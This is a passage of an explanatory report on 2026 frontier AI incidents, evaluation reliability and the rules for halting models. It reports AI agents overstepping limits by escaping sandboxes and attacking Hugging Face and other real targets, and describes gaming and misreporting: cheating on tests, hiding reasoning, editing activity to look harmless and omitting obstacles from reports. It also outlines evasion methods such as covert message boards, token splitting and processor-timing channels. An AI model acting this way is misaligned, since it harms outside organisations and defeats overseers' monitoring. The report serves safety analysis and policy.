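Other testers have also found models cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, and more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. These are minimum rates, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found some models that had obtained the solution to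 a task and others that had exploited the way tasks were scored.

Evaluators can't rely on a model's own account to identify cheating on tests. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reads the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. Cheating that spoils a test of ability can still be evidence about the model's tendencies.

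### Flawed tasks and artificial settings

AISI once misconfigured a cyber test in a way that made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model lacked the ability to solve the task. The configuration error on the hardened network instead made that task easier. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

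Old test tasks are also a problem because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. For this reason, OpenAI assembled a set of 20 newer software flaws after a model got a perfect score on a public benchmark.

Even a test without errors may differ from real life in important ways. AISI's hardened network had no cloud services or real users, but most organisations rely on cloud services to manage their logins. The test can't show whether such an organisation would be easier or harder to break into than the test network.

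### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes work out that they are in a test. In April, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may behave worse because it thinks that its actions have no real effects. The security company Sophos compares three Claude models that reached real systems during tests. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that the systems were real. Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

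Testers can look for signs of such beliefs in a model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI says Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

This complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. The company simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which is a more realistic test than an invented puzzle. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, so the lower count could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that it wrote less of its misbehaviour down.

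METR had anticipated this problem in June. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, because the same monitoring might catch worse ones. But it warned that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI agrees that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

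### Actions nobody asked for

The most alarming evidence about models' tendencies comes from a test of their hacking ability. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

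In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that the real target uses. It researched the maintainers of an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

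According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't say how the agents were permitted to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. The software developer Simon Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. These conditions explain how the agents could attack real targets but not fully why they did, since some agents exceeded their scope even when their instructions were enough to solve the exercise as intended.

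Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is too few to rule out a rate of 6%. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned action, even under the same conditions.

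In September AISI reported on simulated supply-chain attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The classifiers were again off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that GPT-6 Astra had a summary of earlier failed attempts. It invented identities and sent harmless contributions to win a reviewer's approval for its malicious code.

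Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no. But even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

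The 29.2% figure depends on both the model's tendency to attack and its ability to succeed, because it counts only completed attacks. A less capable model that tried just as often would have scored lower. AISI considers the main limitation of the results to be that the models were aware they were in a simulation, though it thinks Astra could possibly attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

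OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test infrastructure, which was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it hadn't trained Astra on traps like this one, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks. It also warns that the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

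Both rankings may be right, because a model can learn to leave the test infrastructure alone and still deceive a software maintainer. Instructions also affect how often a model misbehaves. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as unauthorised payments or data leaks in 18.8% of runs, but in only 8.0% when it had a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. A developer that reports a single rate of misbehaviour should therefore also describe the temptation in the test and the instructions the model was given.

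### Why a failure usually tells us more than a pass

A model fails a test of dangerous ability if it does the harmful thing and passes if it doesn't. One genuine failure proves that the ability exists. A pass may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave it too little time, or that it held back.

Suppose that half of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. A test detects it in 60% of the models that have it, and wrongly fails 2% of those that don't. Then 300 models with the ability and 10 without it fail, so a model that fails has a 97% chance of having the ability. Of the 690 that pass, 200 have it, so a pass lowers the probability only from 50% to 29%.

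This reasoning depends on false alarms being rare. If cheating, leaked answers or configuration errors made 40% of the harmless models fail, a failure would raise the probability that a model is dangerous only from 50% to 60%.

A model's failure on a safety test is weaker evidence for claims that the test did not examine. One test showed that two models could take over a hardened network when run without their safeguards, but this is weak evidence that a member of the public could get them to do so. When testing how a model tends to behave, testers may also keep changing a scenario until the model misbehaves. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test, which involved a message board full of improper instructions, to bring out bad behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. This result shows that such behaviour is possible, but is weak evidence of how common it is.

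A model's failure on a test can be strong evidence of safety when the tested task is much easier than the harmful act. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes watching for skills that a model would need to carry out a dangerous act. If a model can't turn a known flaw into working attack code, even with generous help, it almost certainly can't carry out an attack that depends on finding and exploiting new ones. But testers have to choose a skill that the attacker needs. The hackers that CrowdStrike described in October relied largely on stolen or guessed passwords, so a model that couldn't write exploits might have helped them almost as much as one that could.

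## Models that have been stopped, and the evidence behind each decision

Most of the halts of 2026 began when a model did something nobody had set out to test. The US government forced one halt, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose the others. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The table lists the main voluntary halts, with the companies' stated reasons and dates.

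| When | What stopped | Evidence | How long | What changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Ended several weeks before 20 July | New tests, more training, monitoring of whole sessions |
| 25 July | OpenAI: all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack | The attack | Open-ended | Any new use needs review and tight restrictions |
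| By 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | The attack | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| August | OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Varied by project | A move to stricter environments |
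| August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Claude models' actions against real systems | Ended by 31 August | Rules for testers, monitoring that can end a run |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor, manual review of some environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs and training without internet access |
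| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within its authority and reporting its work | Permanent | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. The models worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server running a program called Artifactory.

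According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

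In late June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised staff that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board.

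Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and they rebuilt the board by writing messages in folder names. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face access credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal its secrets, and another agent used a different flaw to run commands there. Agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running code on a Hugging Face machine. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

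METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's systems set off an alarm. While investigating, OpenAI staff found credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to link the break-in to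 its own agents.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Some of the problems may have been impossible. The set of 898 included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents that worked on a problem for longer were also more likely to join the board.

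Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased during training.

METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent with that aim. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

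OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says its standard software and instructions for customers can make models over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. Both claims come from the company's own tests after the event. The first claim is only partly reassuring, because staff got an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

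OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, which supports the case for rules that also cover training and internal testing.

### Incidents at other developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these to a mistake in an outside company's test environment, which left the internet accessible although the models had been told they had no access. In one case, the test's fictional target also had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks some of the models may have explained away signs that their targets were real, but it also faults their willingness to do harm to solve a test. A few days later, AISI reported the actions of Mythos 5 against real people and organisations.

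The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, which carries a Bloomberg report, also mentions breaches by Google DeepMind and Meta models. When OpenAI reviewed old records, it found that its models had also disrupted an Australian government website and accessed information on the sites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

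### Halting internal use

OpenAI had suspended internal use of one model before it knew about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work unaided for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the experiment's public instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, and submitted its work to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method.

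In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and reassembled it later so that the scanner wouldn't detect it. Each step could look harmless on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and said on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion since. On the same day, it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement covered only one model under the new safeguards, and OpenAI was running other models elsewhere without them.

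### Astra and a written threshold

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to stop work at several stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

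Astra took no part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI concluded that the model might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, it had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws.

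This is the clearest case in which a company applied a capability threshold it had written in advance. Crossing the threshold led to delays and tighter security, and some Astra projects had to wait until staff moved them to stricter environments. OpenAI still planned to release Astra because it judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, an expense that continues after the pause ends.

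### Anthropic's pauses and an earlier warning

Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside testers until the testers agreed to new practices. Testers must now check that each environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it while it works. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them.

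In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, for instance by writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system that managed them. During that time, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

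To find out whether such flaws cause dangerous behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model was prone to breaking out of its restricted environment and attacking other companies' systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This is useful evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks, but weaker evidence that the public models are safe, because another AI model simulated everything the tested models did, and Claude models had already attacked real systems in July.

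### The September escape

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got past its internet restrictions during training. It sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand more than two hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes.

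The questions were harmless, but the agent had found a gap in defences that OpenAI had just rebuilt. OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models and abandoned training the one that had escaped. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked whether the company would fix the underlying problem or just patch the gap and start again.

The gap was one of many. After July, OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for services such as logging and authentication. When it had its own agents attack its training environments, they found flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents on separate virtual machines also found a way to communicate by measuring how quickly a processor loaded data.

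The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Frontier models now train on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards "justify" it but hasn't explained what those safeguards would be.

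Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, in November.

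It is unclear whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or started again from an earlier version. If the company followed its new rule, any training of GPT-6.2 after 1 October took place without internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises the model's professional work and lower cost. These are reasons to release it, but they don't show that the earlier faults are gone.

The safety results are mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that on most alignment tests GPT-6.2 behaves much like GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had, but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports its work. Poor communication with users was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Its replacement, GPT-6.2, may still communicate better, since the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs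 of recognising tests and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so its good results deserve less confidence.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards instead of withholding the model, as it had when the model was rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, but its explanation cited no numerical limit that the model had exceeded.

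### How the decisions compare

Better alarms alone would not have prevented these incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. In September, OpenAI's reviewer responded promptly, but the mechanism for stopping the run failed. OpenAI is now defining which behaviours require a halt and who may order one, which should help staff who hesitate to interrupt an expensive experiment.

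Outsiders saw the most evidence about the Hugging Face attack, because METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour and Hugging Face had its own records. For the long-running model and GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has little beyond OpenAI's account. On 22 October METR and Redwood also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

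Both companies restarted most work once they could contain their models better, but before they fully understood why the models had misbehaved. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its cyber tests and most of its reinforcement learning, but was still investigating its models' motives. A good reason for this order is that researchers need to run a model to study it. But it makes safety depend heavily on containment, which OpenAI's agents had got around twice in less than three months.

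## How strong the evidence must be, and who must supply it

OpenAI resumed training in October after reporting that it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected. This is a weaker claim than saying no way existed, and whether it was enough evidence to resume depends on the rule one applies.

A rule for halting a model must specify who has to produce the evidence (the burden of proof) and how convincing it must be (the standard of proof). Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model is unsafe. The model stays in use if a regulator must show that it is more likely unsafe than not, but is halted if the developer must show with 95% certainty that it is safe.

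### Four standards

| A halt is due when | Who must supply the evidence | If the evidence is missing | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crosses a capability threshold | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer | The model goes ahead | Missing an ability the tests didn't bring out; halting a model that has good safeguards |
| The estimated risk exceeds a set level | Whoever makes the estimate | Assumptions fill the gap | Trusting a precise number that rests on guesswork |
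| The developer hasn't made a safety case | The developer | The model waits | Holding back a safe model; accepting a persuasive but wrong argument |
| The regulator has shown harm | The regulator | The model stays in use | Acting after the damage |

Other industries often use the second standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

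A risk limit, unlike a capability threshold, forces a company to say how much danger it will accept. But nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to estimate their frequency, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the thresholds.

A safety case puts the burden on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The argument has to concern a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". A case for letting 200 engineers use a model therefore does little to show whether publishing its weights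 would be safe.

It makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence because it has the model, the records and the staff, but the developer is then arguing in its own favour. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them, and want the thresholds to include a margin of safety for uncertainty.

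### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying these is easier than building them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be.

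A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

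OpenAI applied different standards to Astra as the model moved towards release. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), doubt about whether Astra was Critical was enough for the company to slow its development. In September, OpenAI released the model despite rating it Critical, which the framework allows if the safeguards are sufficient.

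OpenAI justified the release with its own tests of Astra's refusals and of whether Astra would attack off-limits targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but no outsider had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was under way in mid-August. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition, so the company had apparently reached its highest threshold before it finished revising the rules for that threshold.

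Google's framework sets "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold below each. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google said a later version might reach the full level within months and sped up its work on safeguards. An early alert leaves some room for test error and gives a company time to prepare before it has to choose between stopping and proceeding without safeguards. Since September 2025 Google has also promised to review a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a relevant level, though it makes these judgments itself.

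Anthropic used to make the clearest promise to stop. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now commits to holding back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The change is defensible because one company's pause may prevent little harm if others build the same thing a month later. But leading developers are usually only a few months apart, so this condition may almost never require anyone to stop. Anthropic has since voluntarily paused some training and delayed its next model. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei now wants binding rules, arguing that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger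 the public. Anthropic's retreat in February shows how little such commitments bind a company.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed moving the burden of proof to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

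Under OpenAI's procedure, as 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team that wants to train a model explains how it will align, contain and monitor that model. Somebody from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the first team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a flaw that may invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

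The automatic pause is the most useful part, because it stops the model if nobody responds. In July and September, training or testing continued after an alert because people or machinery failed to stop it. The vetoes and the dissent should help when one team is too eager, but they are less useful if the whole company is under pressure to release something, because everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

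By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it went to customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI said it had also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

Less than two weeks later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer prove its safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A single number is convenient, but the company's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't say who would enforce the thresholds. The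 Standards Authority for Frontier AI could do so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set it up by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It would make the rules more uniform, but the companies being restricted would still write them.

### Which laws can stop a model

| Law | What it requires | Can officials stop a model under it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
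| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report on new models and serious incidents | No, but they can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No, but they can seek fines |

The Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself. It needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale to order new safeguards. The Act requires only that a restriction or recall be "necessary and appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion. A provider that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's highest court. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they would be of little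 use against a dangerous training run in California.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have gone further by forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

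OpenAI says it supported both laws and Illinois's SB 315. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, groups the three together and encourages states to converge on their common safeguards, so the Illinois measure presumably takes a similar approach. He also endorsed two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which would set standards for outside assessors and AI auditors. Audits can reveal that a company ignored its own threshold, but someone else still needs the power to act on the finding.

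The legal rules also fit released models better than unreleased ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules, covers its released models but only in some cases the models it uses internally. But most of the halts in 2026 concerned training, testing or internal use.

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to stop an unsafe model, so the Commerce Department had to rely on export law in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support a compulsory framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced one such bill in June. In September, senators from both parties were preparing their own safety bill, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum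 on the Hill* (2026). Crowell & Moring warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Other proposals place the burden differently. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. It would set a capability threshold that developers could not cross, however good their safeguards. Amodei would let developers proceed if their safeguards kept up with their models' abilities, with state agencies or licensed third parties running the tests, InfoCom reports. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

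### How American regulators stop a drug trial

American drug law splits the burden between the company and the regulator. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can impose a hold before or during the trial if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. The agency has to act to prevent or stop a trial, but it doesn't have to prove that the drug has hurt anyone.

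Unless the danger is immediate, the FDA tries to settle a problem with the company before putting its clinical trial on hold. An official can impose the hold by telephone, with a brief reason, but the FDA must send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial can resume when the FDA agrees.

This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, but AI would need shorter deadlines. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under the FDA's timetable the full explanation could have arrived after they ended.

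A clinical hold stops a drug trial without taking approved drugs away from patients, so it is a better precedent for halting training or a planned release than for withdrawing an AI model people already use. Regulators can also disagree with each other even when they have an established procedure. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid vaccine trials after a British participant developed an unexplained neurological illness. Britain let its trial resume within a week, but the American trial didn't restart until late October.

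### When a halt is worth its cost

A halt is worthwhile if the expected harm it would prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the chance that a model causes some harm if nobody intervenes, L the size of that harm, r the share of the expected harm that a halt would prevent, and C the cost of the halt. The rule is to halt if p × L × r > C, or equivalently if p > C / (L × r).

Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion, a halt would prevent half of it, and the halt would cost $1 billion. The line is then 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%. It moves a long way if people disagree about the other numbers:

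| Change to the example | Halt if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The harm would cost $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| The harm would cost $10 billion | 20% |
| The halt would prevent a tenth of the harm | 10% |
| The halt would prevent 0.5% of the harm | Never, since p would have to be 200% |

Many arguments that seem to be about whether a model is dangerous are about r. When Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 could, it was arguing that withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent little. People who oppose a slowdown because China will catch up make the same kind of argument. Amodei's hope for cures and a maintainer's complaint about losing a model halfway through a repair are both about C.

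The rule also helps explain why a developer and the public may set different thresholds for a halt. If a developer would bear the whole cost of the halt but only a tenth of the damage, its threshold in the first example is 20%, ten times too high. Officials may set the threshold too low, because voters are more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a missed discovery.

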